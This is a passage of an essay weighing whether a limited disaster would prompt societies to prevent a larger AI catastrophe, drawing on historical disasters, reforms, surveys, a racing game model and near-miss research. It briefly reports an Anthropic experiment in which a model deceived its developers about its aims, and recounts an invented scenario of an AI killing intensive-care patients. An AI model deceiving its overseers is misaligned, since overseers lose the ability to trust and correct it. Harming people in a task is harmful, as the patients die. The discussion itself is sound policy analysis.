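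Someone who hopes for a warning disaster because of the lives it would save should look at the fall from 50 to 30 per cent. The gap between 26 and 6 per cent is no argument against her hope, because a warning doesn't make a safe technology dangerous. Across the 116 worlds, the response prevents 20 catastrophes, an average fall of about 17 percentage points, and that is the figure to compare with n/N. (If somebody staged a disaster, it would be no more likely to happen where the technology was dangerous, and the average fall would be only 4 points.)

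The other two figures also matter to her, because they show what kind of news she is hoping for. If she doesn't know whether the technology is dangerous, she should hope that it is safe and nothing happens, just as a person in bed who doesn't know whether there is a fire hopes for a quiet night and wants the alarm to ring only if the building is burning. It makes sense for her to hope for a warning only on the condition that the technology is dangerous. The executive in Russell's story seems to have taken the danger as settled, which is why a Chernobyl could look like good news to him.

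Surveys about AI tend to mix up the two effects. In spring 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a permanent collapse by 2100 if, before 2030, an AI system caused more than 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage within three days. The worried group's median answer was 32 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if no such event occurred. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants were considering everything the event would reveal about the world, rather than trying to isolate its effect. The higher figure therefore may not be a prediction that warnings make matters worse, since someone who expected an excellent response could have given the same answers.

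The worried group also considered two escalating disasters, with the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing 10 billion dollars of damage within three years of the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the participants' median risk was 37 per cent if the disasters happened and 23 per cent if not. After about an hour, the risk if the disasters happened fell to 17 per cent, while the risk if not stayed at 23. If they still regarded the disasters as evidence of danger, they must have expected the response to lower the risk by more than that evidence raised it. The group had only 11 people, and the "if not" figures were inferred from their other answers, so the results support little more than the conclusion that a little extra thought can reverse the result.

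A later study by the same institute, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), suggests that even a warning without deaths can be a sign of greater danger. It asked experts about AI systems taking over administrative power, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for more than a year. The handful who answered thought extinction more than twice as likely if something like this happened by 2030. Eight skilled forecasters in the study, who were more sceptical about AI risk, expected to learn most from an event that combined large-scale deaths from AI with an ineffectual response, which would be evidence about governments as well as the technology.

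### Tiny chances of enormous losses

When the required fall in risk is only 1 in 267,000, people can make a case for almost any disaster. If a ferry sinks and 300 people drown, the sinking lowered expected deaths as long as there was more than about a 1 in 27 million chance that one of the passengers would otherwise have destroyed humanity. Counting future people makes the problem worse. If 12.5 trillion lives depend on avoiding extinction, as in the calculation based on Parfit's example, a disaster that kills 30,000 people needs to lower the risk by only about 1 in 417 million. Philosophers call this reasoning fanatical, because it allows a large enough benefit to justify any sacrifice, however unlikely the benefit is.

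The ferry might equally have been carrying the person who would have saved humanity. If we have no reason to think one story more likely than the other, the two cancel out, leaving only the 300 deaths to consider. The same applies to a warning disaster if its defenders can say only that it might help. However large N is, they need a reason to believe that the response would lower the risk more than it raised it.

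Small probabilities can matter when there is good evidence for them. If engineers found a fault with a 1 in 267,000 chance of killing everybody, a government would be right to spend a lot of money to repair it, and few people would call that fanatical. Treating very small probabilities as zero, as some philosophers propose, makes the conclusion depend on how someone divides up the risks. A person who ignored every one-in-a-million chance of extinction could ignore a thousand of them in a row and accept a total risk of about one in a thousand.

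The objection therefore defeats arguments that rely only on the size of the stakes. It doesn't apply to the executive's argument, which doesn't depend on a tiny probability. He thought the danger was large and that a disaster would greatly reduce it, though he might be wrong about both.

### Nobody knows how much the risk would fall

A more troubling objection is that nobody can estimate p − q. The larger catastrophe may have no precedent, the warning disaster has not happened, and the political response to it is hard to predict. Past disasters are only indirect evidence of how societies would respond.

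A decision does not always require a precise estimate. If all the plausible values of p − q lie between 1 and 10 percentage points, a disaster that kills 30,000 people can be expected to save fewer lives than it takes when 100,000 are at stake, and far more when eight billion are. The decision is harder when the disaster might also raise the risk, because p − q could then be negative.

Suppose the response will move the risk by 5 percentage points, but nobody is sure in which direction. With a million lives at stake, the warning lowers expected deaths only if the response is more than 80 per cent likely to help. With everyone's life at stake, anything noticeably above 50 per cent is enough. Even that lower standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because informed people disagree about whether the response would help. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected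 warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while Bensinger thinks a major response would probably do harm.

If we know nothing about how people would respond to a warning disaster, we have no reason to prefer it. Someone who thinks the response is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount should expect no change in risk, so no expected benefit offsets the 30,000 deaths. Anyone who says the disaster would be for the best therefore needs evidence that people would respond well, though they don't need an exact figure.

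### Compared with doing what?

It is fairer to compare a warning disaster with the best prevention available without one than with doing nothing. If r is the risk that would remain after such prevention, then r replaces p in the formula, and the warning disaster is better only if r − q exceeds n/N.

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 1 million people has a 20 per cent chance of happening if nobody acts, and a 15 per cent chance after a warning disaster that kills 30,000. Compared with inaction, the warning lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which saves 50,000 lives on average, more than the 30,000 lost. If ordinary safety laws could lower the risk to 16 per cent, the warning would lower it by only 1 point more than the laws, saving 10,000 further lives on average, fewer than the 30,000 lost. If the laws could lower the risk to 14 per cent, they would be better than the warning however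 many people the catastrophe would kill, because they would reduce the risk further without the 30,000 deaths.

A defender of the executive would say that prevention is not available if nobody will carry it out. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that measures that look infeasible now, such as pauses in AI development and mandatory oversight, may become open to discussion only after a concrete incident. If governments will do nothing until then, r equals p and the original comparison still holds.

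Whether that reply works depends on who is making it. A bystander who predicts that ministers will not act may compare the disaster with what would actually happen, but a minister cannot call a disaster the best case because she will otherwise fail to pass a law that she could pass tomorrow. The executive is somewhere in between, since he cannot regulate his competitors but has some say over his own company's safety spending and releases. The more of the missing prevention he could provide himself, the less he can treat its absence as fixed. If a near miss or a convincing demonstration would persuade governments just as well, the disaster has to be compared with a warning that kills nobody.

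## Have disasters led societies to prevent worse ones?

The best guide to how people would respond to a warning disaster is how they responded to earlier disasters. Governments sometimes adopted safety rules that still protect people a century later, but at other times they did almost nothing, or did something that killed more people. The political scientists John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland have tried to explain why the responses differ so much.

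### Focusing events and policy windows

In the late 1970s, Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and congressional staff in Washington to find out why governments take up some problems and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three processes that run mostly independently. People come to see a condition as a problem, often because of an alarming statistic or a crisis. Specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. The political situation changes as the public mood shifts and elections bring in new people.

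Major changes become likely when the three come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster can open one by making a problem hard to ignore. Somebody must then present a proposal as the answer, and politicians must have a reason to accept it. The window soon closes, because attention moves elsewhere or officials appoint a commission and feel they have done enough. Kingdon thought a disaster rarely changed the agenda by itself and mattered most when it confirmed an existing worry.

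If he was right, the people who benefit from a disaster are those who already have a plan, whether or not it addresses the cause. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of the September 11 attacks, after which the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq, as some American officials had wanted to do before the attacks. Politicians might similarly use a small AI disaster to ban much more powerful systems, but only if people in several governments had prepared for the opportunity.

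Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls disasters focusing events, meaning calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. He counted an event as a potential focusing event if it was sudden and fairly rare, did harm or revealed that greater harm was possible, affected a particular area or group, and became known to officials and the public at about the same time. The last condition matters because it leaves officials no time to prepare their account of events. Groups that had been losing the argument can point to the damage, which defenders of existing policy then have to explain away. If the groups that want change are well organised, the attention can lead to new laws.

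Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony to Congress. He found that greater damage and more news coverage generally went with more attention to the underlying problem, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Thomas A. Birkland*. But the politics that followed varied widely among the four types of disaster.

Seismologists and engineers were organised, and they used each earthquake to argue for research and stronger buildings. No comparable group campaigned on hurricanes, so the hearings on them dealt mostly with relief for the victims. Oil spills set environmental groups against the industry. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on who should pay for spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Nuclear power had equally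 determined opponents, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania left no visible damage outside the plant, and critics and the industry disagreed about whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the safety systems worked.

One disaster may also not be enough. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland argued that governments learn from the accumulated experience of several events, so someone who hopes for a single warning disaster may in effect be hoping for several. Learning can stay local too. Specialists know that earthquakes threaten cities outside California, such as Memphis, but the public there worries about them much less.

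### Reforms that lasted

The cases below differ greatly in how quickly people acted, but once they had set up a law or an institution it usually survived.

| Disaster | A main change that followed | Time taken | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912 | First international convention on safety at sea | 21 months | Later versions still apply |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn 1961 | US law requiring proof that new drugs work | Under 1 year | Still applies |
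| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Industry body that inspects US reactors | 9 months | Still operates |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaty on reporting nuclear accidents | 5 months | Still applies |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | Still applies |
| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | Emergency approval of diagnostic tests | About 1 year | Used against Covid-19 |
| Covid-19, 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years to adoption | Too early to tell |

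When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people, it had more lifeboats than the law required. British rules based the number of lifeboats on a ship's tonnage, but the requirement stopped rising at 10,000 tons. The *Titanic* was more than four times that size, and its boats had room for only about half the people aboard. In January 1914, governments signed a convention that required lifeboat places for everyone and a constant radio watch, and set up a patrol to look for icebergs. The First World War prevented the convention from taking effect as planned, but several countries enacted parts of it anyway. Governments have replaced it four times, and the 1974 version, much amended, still applies.

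The thalidomide disaster made possible a reform whose main new requirement addressed a different problem. Doctors in dozens of countries had prescribed the drug as a sedative and for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices, and his bill was in trouble. After newspapers reported Kelsey's refusal in July 1962, Congress passed a version of the bill within three months. Its most important new requirement was proof that a drug works. That would not have addressed the main problem with thalidomide, which was effective as a sedative but caused malformations. Kelsey had blocked it under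 the existing law.

This was an especially useful instance of Kingdon's policy window, because the resulting rule has kept many worthless drugs off the market. The rule also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients had fallen by more than half, and that patients lost more from the delays than they gained from the rule. Other economists disputed how much of the fall the law had caused.

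Chernobyl is the executive's model for a disaster that makes governments regulate. The Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish monitors picked up the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted a treaty that requires countries to report such accidents quickly, and Soviet engineers began modifying other reactors of the same type. But governments took eight years to adopt a general convention on nuclear safety, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties for poor performance. The undamaged reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last one ran until December 2000. These reforms were worthwhile, but they fall well short of firm government control of a dangerous technology.

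In all these cases, people were also mostly trying to prevent a repeat of what had just happened. The lifeboat rule protects passengers on the next sinking ship, and drug testing protects the next patients. The executive's argument requires reforms that would prevent a far deadlier catastrophe, which might also have a different cause.

Preventing a repeat is easier when experts can find out what went wrong. *Will there be warning shots?* describes the fire that killed the three crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers traced its probable source to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and found that the pure-oxygen atmosphere and flammable materials had made it worse. They redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. American air-crash investigators work in the same way. Developers cannot examine an AI system part by part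 like this, because nobody designed its inner workings piece by piece. They usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the system until the behaviour becomes rare. After an AI disaster, governments might be willing to act before anyone knew how to prevent another one.

### A small outbreak and a huge one

South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, may be the closest historical match for a warning disaster that helped a society prepare for a worse one. A traveller brought the disease into the country, and it spread through hospitals while officials were slow to test people and withheld the hospitals' names. The outbreak killed 38 people. Afterwards, the government allowed laboratories to use unapproved tests in an emergency and gave its disease investigators more staff and stronger legal powers. Within weeks of Covid-19's arrival in 2020, South Korean laboratories were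 testing thousands of people a day.

By the end of 2021, about 5,600 South Koreans had died of Covid. At the American death rate, about 128,000 would have died. If the reforms after MERS explain only 1 per cent of that difference, they saved more than 1,200 people, over thirty times as many as MERS killed in the country. The true share could be higher or lower, and Japan and New Zealand also had few Covid deaths in those years without having had a similar outbreak before. Even so, the case supports the idea that a small disaster can prepare a society for a much larger one of a similar kind.

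Covid should have been an overwhelming warning about worse pandemics. Governments did strengthen the international rules for declaring health emergencies, and in May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. But they postponed the most contentious part, an annex on how countries should share samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines and medicines. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and 60 must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

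The negotiators' deadline for the annex was May 2026. The WHO's 2003 tobacco convention needed only 40 ratifications and still took 21 months to come into force, so even on the original timetable the Pandemic Agreement would almost certainly not have been in force in late 2026. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, took no part in adopting the agreement.

Governments did even less about gain-of-function research, in which laboratories modify viruses to make them more infectious or more lethal, although experts had pointed out its dangers before Covid. Scientists still dispute whether Covid came from a laboratory accident, but *Will there be warning shots?* argues that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to get the riskiest experiments banned. In August 2025 such research continued with few global restrictions, although the US government seemed inclined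 to stop funding it. The argument over Covid's origins may have made agreement harder by turning laboratory safety into a partisan issue.

Covid killed hundreds of thousands of times as many people as MERS had killed in South Korea, yet it produced a slower and less complete reform. South Korea needed only its own government to act, while the Pandemic Agreement needs dozens of governments to act. This comparison gives little support to the idea that a larger warning disaster brings a proportionately stronger response.

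### Deaths that never became a turning point

The WHO attributes about 7 million deaths a year to air pollution and about 1.2 million to road crashes. Road crashes alone kill over 3,200 people a day, more than the September 11 attacks did. Yet neither toll has ever set off a worldwide emergency. Birkland's definition helps explain why. These deaths are common, continuous and spread across every country, so people never all learn of them on the same day. Most victims of air pollution die of ordinary heart and lung diseases, and doctors cannot tell which patients would have lived in cleaner air.

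London's smog of December 1952 killed some 4,000 people within about a week by early estimates, and perhaps 12,000 by later ones. Coal smoke had been killing Londoners for centuries, but never so many in a few days. The government was at first reluctant to act, but an official inquiry and pressure from members of parliament led to the Clean Air Act of 1956.

Countries have reduced road deaths without a dramatic crash spurring them to act. In the United States, Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) and a series of Senate hearings helped bring about a federal vehicle safety law in 1966. Deaths per mile driven have since fallen by about three-quarters, though better roads, medicine and laws against drunk driving also contributed. In 1997, Sweden adopted a policy of aiming for no road deaths, also without a disaster to prompt it. These examples count against the executive's belief that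 governments will not regulate until something terrible happens. But these successes were slow, and tens of thousands of people were dying on American roads every year while the government worked out what to do.

### Two industries that were already in trouble

American power companies had nearly stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the dates don't support the common belief that the accident stopped the building of reactors in the United States. The companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and they had also begun to cancel earlier orders. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected, while construction costs and interest rates rose.

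After the accident, companies finished dozens of reactors that were already under construction, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990. But the accident added to costs and delays, because regulators paused new operating licences for about a year and then required expensive changes. It probably also helped keep orders from recovering. Its clearest benefit was the industry's own inspection body, which the power companies set up because they feared another accident at any plant would ruin them all.

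The *Hindenburg* is similarly remembered as the accident that ended the passenger airship. It caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras. Commercial airship travel stopped almost at once, because hardly anyone would have boarded another ship filled with hydrogen. But Britain had already abandoned its airships after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, and the US Navy had lost the *Akron* with 73 men in 1933 and the *Macon* two years later. Aeroplanes were also taking over. Pan American was carrying passengers across the Pacific before the fire, and it began flying them across the Atlantic in 1939.

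Germany could have kept flying airships with helium, which does not burn, but the United States controlled nearly all the supply and refused to sell it to the Nazi government. The *Hindenburg* fire ended an airship industry that had already lost several ships and was about to lose its customers to faster airplanes.

In both examples, which are often used to argue that one spectacular accident can halt a technology, investors or customers already had good reasons to leave. An industry with fast-growing sales would have more money to defend itself and more users who wanted it to continue.

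### Responses that killed people

After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors. Power companies burned more imported gas, oil and coal, and electricity prices rose. Some regions had depended on nuclear power much more than others, so prices rose by different amounts, in places by more than a third. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, asked whether people had died because they could no longer afford to keep warm. They estimated how much electricity use fell as prices rose, and then how much mortality increased in very cold weather.

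An earlier version of their paper put the additional deaths at about 1,280 between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 per cent of the population. If people elsewhere reacted in the same way, the national figure would be above 4,500. Officials have attributed one death to radiation from the accident, while more than 2,000 people in Fukushima prefecture, most of them old, died from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath. Some of the evacuees were fleeing the tsunami, but the responses to the accident appear to have killed far more people than the radiation has.

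The government could have avoided the deaths from cold without giving up nuclear safety, by subsidising heating for poor and elderly people or letting the safest reactors reopen sooner. Japan also created a more independent nuclear regulator and made plants prepare for larger tsunamis, reforms that may prevent another accident. The estimate covers the years without nuclear power and excludes deaths from the additional air pollution.

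Germany responded to the same accident by closing roughly half its nuclear capacity in 2011, according to emLab's *Out of phase*, written by one of the economists who studied the policy. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) applied machine learning to hourly power plant data to estimate how much electricity each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, then estimated how the extra smoke affected people's health.

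Germany's nuclear phase-out led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. It cost society about 12 billion dollars a year, more than 70 per cent of it from those deaths. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) gave a lower range of 3 to 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths, so the original death toll may also be too high. They concluded that the phase-out would be worth its cost only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident.

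By a rough calculation, if closing the reactors caused 1,100 deaths a year, it would have to prevent an accident as deadly as Chernobyl, at 4,000 deaths, about once every four years to offset those deaths. If the accident would kill 30,000 people, the closures would have to prevent one about every 27 years. No country's reactors have had a record close to that bad. Even if the closures caused only 300 deaths a year, they would have to prevent a Chernobyl about every 13 years.

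Fukushima's share of the blame for this is less certain. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. When she reversed the extension, she largely returned to the 2002 plan, which a later government might have done anyway. But the disaster gave her a reason to close several reactors at once, and the deaths came from burning coal to replace their power.

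The public's response to September 11 killed some people even without a new law. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suggested that many Americans had driven instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. He compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in the previous five years. Air travel had dropped, traffic had increased most on rural interstate highways, and about 350 more people than expected had died on the roads, which is more than died aboard the four hijacked planes. Two years later, he extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,500 additional deaths.

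Gigerenzer's method shows that more people died than in a typical earlier year, but not that all the extra victims would otherwise have flown. Another group of psychologists found the increase mainly in the north-eastern states, along with more drunk driving, and suspected that stress was partly to blame. Either explanation would make the extra deaths a consequence of the attacks. If Gigerenzer's figure is right, the reaction caused about half as many deaths as the attacks themselves, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

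As American officials concentrated on terrorism, they also let the government's ability to deal with natural disasters decline. Birkland considers this shift partly responsible for the weaknesses that Hurricane Katrina exposed in 2005, when well over a thousand people died.

Even the admirable reforms after the *Titanic* may have contributed to a disaster. In July 1915, the Great Lakes passenger steamer *Eastland* rolled over at its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. Its owners had just added lifeboats and rafts, partly to prepare for a new law that was sensible for ocean liners. But the *Eastland* was already top-heavy and had nearly capsized before, and the historian George Hilton argued that the extra weight on its upper decks made it fatally unstable.

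In most of these cases, people moved away from the danger they had just seen towards one they noticed less. None of the responses seems to have made a larger catastrophe more likely, so they don't confirm Bensinger's fear that a warning would do so. But the deaths from these responses have to be added to the warning disaster's toll.

### When rivals are racing

The governments that rewrote the rules for ships and drugs after disasters were not racing each other to develop them. A disaster might do less to slow such a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses game theory to argue that a limited AI disaster would not by itself slow the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all the intellectual work people do.

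His model has two players, such as the United States and China. The first to deploy the technology pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the winner gets a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe would harm both players equally, so its severity doesn't affect whether a player does better by leading or following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I.

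Suppose the prize is worth 50, deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. The leader can expect to lose 35 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead. Now suppose a warning disaster convinces both players that a catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000. The leader can expect to lose 485 and the follower 500, so each still gains 15 by going first. Both would be better off if neither deployed the system. Tan calls the range of cases where they race anyway the "suicide region".

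A warning could even speed up the race if each player trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, because the more a player fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to keep the decision out of its rival's hands. In the same example, suppose each player thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. The advantage of going first is then 25 if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and 115 if it counts as a loss of 1,000.

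The result depends heavily on the assumption that a player who waits cannot stop the rival from deploying. Tan contrasts this with a model from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which both players choose whether to race before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh what a player could gain by going first. A disaster that made both sides more afraid could then produce the cooperation that Tan thinks unlikely. So his conclusion may not apply if each government still believes the other might hold back.

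Tan also assumes that the winner gets nearly all the benefits of a safe system. If the players split them equally, neither would gain by paying to go first. He also assumes that both players are equally exposed to the catastrophe, which he admits may not be true in practice.

Another limitation is that Tan treats the warning mainly as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. A warning might also persuade people that their systems are more likely to fail, and that probability does not cancel out of the comparison. If the chance of a safe system fell from 50 to 10 per cent for both players in the first example, the leader's expected share of the prize would be worth only 5, less than the cost of 10, so neither would want to go first. But AI companies and governments imagine prizes so large that even a 10 per cent chance could keep them racing.

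Tan accepts that a warning disaster could work if it led regulators to change the payoffs. They might make developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, or require the winner to share the benefits. His argument is therefore compatible with that of the executive, who hoped for regulation and not just fear. But it suggests that rules in one country would have limited use if its rival carried on, and the slow progress of the Pandemic Agreement is a bad sign for rules that need many governments to agree.

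### The disasters that nobody remembers

Judging the usual effect of disasters from famous examples will probably make people too optimistic. People remember the *Titanic* and thalidomide partly because of the reforms that followed. Safety courses and the institutions created in response still tell their stories, while fewer people tell the stories of disasters that changed nothing.

Suppose only 10 of 100 disasters led to major reforms, and people remember 8 of those 10 but only 5 of the other 90. Then 8 of the 13 remembered disasters, or about 62 per cent, led to reforms, even though the true rate was 10 per cent. Birkland's research is more informative than a list of famous cases because he compared many events of the same kind, including ones that drew little response. But he measured attention and policy, mostly in the United States, and could not count any larger disasters that policy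 changes prevented.

The deadliest peacetime shipwreck was that of the *Doña Paz*, a Philippine ferry that collided with an oil tanker in December 1987. About 4,400 people died, nearly three times as many as on the *Titanic* and slightly more than the lower estimate for Chernobyl. The ferry was carrying far more passengers than its licence allowed. Few people outside the Philippines have heard of the disaster, and it led to no international convention. The same company lost another ferry in 1998, with about 150 deaths, and a third in 2008, with about 800.

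## Can a warning work without mass deaths?

The sinking of the *Doña Paz* showed that a large death toll does not by itself turn a disaster into a warning. If other features matter more, an event with them might warn people without killing anyone.

A warning without mass deaths could reduce risk much less than a disaster would and still be worth as much. Suppose a disaster that killed 30,000 people would cut the risk of a million deaths from 20 per cent to 15. A near miss that killed no one would do as well if it cut the risk only to 18 per cent, because either event would lower the expected death toll by 20,000 overall.

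### What makes an event work as a warning

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what kind of accident could lead humanity to ban research into more powerful AI. The accident would have to be large enough, clearly caused by an AI system, and hard to prevent by adjusting the system, because people will be tempted to blame human error or to assume that engineers can remove the faulty part.

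If an AI system killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely ban the technology, but such an accident is far less likely than a small one. Suppose a minor accident is 80 per cent likely and has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a ban if it happens, a serious one is 20 per cent likely and has a 15 per cent chance, and an enormous one is 1 per cent likely and has a 90 per cent chance. The overall chances of a ban are then 0.8, 3 and 0.9 per cent respectively, so a serious accident is the most likely route to a ban, though different guesses could change the order.

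Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could help with two obstacles to a ban. It could convince people that AI is dangerous and give rival countries something obvious to agree on, such as banning the particular capability that caused the harm. But the profits that tempt companies to carry on would remain.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, puts more weight on the audience. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she argues that an event works as a warning if people already know what evidence would confirm that AI is dangerous, quickly recognise that the event provides it, and can tell from the event what they should do next.

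She imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lower if the patients were dead. It kills several thousand. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. Some people don't believe the finding, and others argue about whether hospitals should keep such sick patients alive. When something similar happens again, people worry less, because they have heard it before.

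Elmore's story is invented, but it shows how thousands of deaths could fail to warn anyone. Real investigators sometimes do better. Doctors took about four years to connect thalidomide with malformed babies in many countries, and the discovery still led to new laws.

Elmore's example of a successful warning is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which killed nobody. She knew the arguments that a machine would need built-in rules of grammar to talk like a person. When one managed without them, she concluded that AI would surpass humans in her lifetime, and she left her job in another field to campaign. Most people who tried ChatGPT didn't react this way, and many investors took it as a reason to build more powerful systems. Elmore says she had done most of the thinking beforehand. Her example is better evidence that a warning needs a prepared audience than that a harmless event can move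 a whole society.

She also thinks experts have wasted some warnings. People who worked on AI safety had expected that if a system deceived its developers about its aims, they would treat that as a reason to stop. When an experiment at Anthropic found a model behaving in roughly this way, they argued about whether it was what they had feared, and the public got used to the idea that chatbots lie. She probably overstates how firmly these experts had agreed beforehand. Still, a warning that specialists cannot interpret is unlikely to persuade anyone else.

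Two cyberattacks show how much visibility matters. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession took much notice. In 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks, the American government imposed its first mandatory cybersecurity rules on pipelines. The Ukrainian attack was technically more impressive, but it happened far from the people who write American rules. The pipeline case also shows that a government can impose binding rules quickly when nobody has died.

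### Why near misses reassure people

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, have found that near misses often make people feel safer, even though a near miss seems to offer the information in a disaster without the deaths. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they argue that managers count near misses as successes and so learn little from them.

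Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about an earlier lucky escape can make people facing a hurricane underestimate the risk. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions after a near miss.

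The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested decisions about leaving home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took greater risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but were more likely to protect themselves if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. This pattern held across levels of expertise.

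Suppose a mudslide stops at a row of trees just above a house. The owner can conclude that the house is in a safe spot, or that she would have died if the trees had stood a few metres to the left. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first interpretation a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. She thinks the interpretation mainly affects people's sense of how much harm the next event would do, not their estimate of how likely it is. If so, repeating the odds to them will not help much.

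A later study, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), compared three groups of people facing a hurricane. Those who had heard about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard nothing. Hearing about a near miss with obvious signs of harm did not have this effect. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

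Some of this optimism may be reasonable, since a house that has survived five hurricanes is probably sturdier than average. The mistake is to credit the house for luck. Tinsley and colleagues mention gas leaks on oil rigs that did not explode partly because nobody happened to be welding nearby, which is no evidence of whether the next leak will explode.

False alarms also do less damage than one might expect. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who evacuated in 1996 before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave again. Moreover, the experiments concern people deciding how to protect themselves, and governments may respond differently. Advisers can explain to a government how narrow an escape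 was, though lobbyists can also argue that the safeguards worked.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whom a commenter quotes under Elmore's post, finds the same ambiguity in the Cold War. Some people are horrified by the times commanders nearly launched nuclear weapons, while others conclude, because no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, that the danger was never serious. Gwern expects early misconduct by AI systems to look "amateurish, incompetent, and perhaps even adorable", like a small child's threat to kill somebody. It is easy to laugh at an attack that everyone survives because the attacker was clumsy, even if the next attacker will be more capable.

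### Learning from close calls in aviation

People cannot learn from a near miss they never hear about. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The public did not hear about it until the 1990s.

Airlines now share warnings from near misses, but it took a crash to make this happen. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

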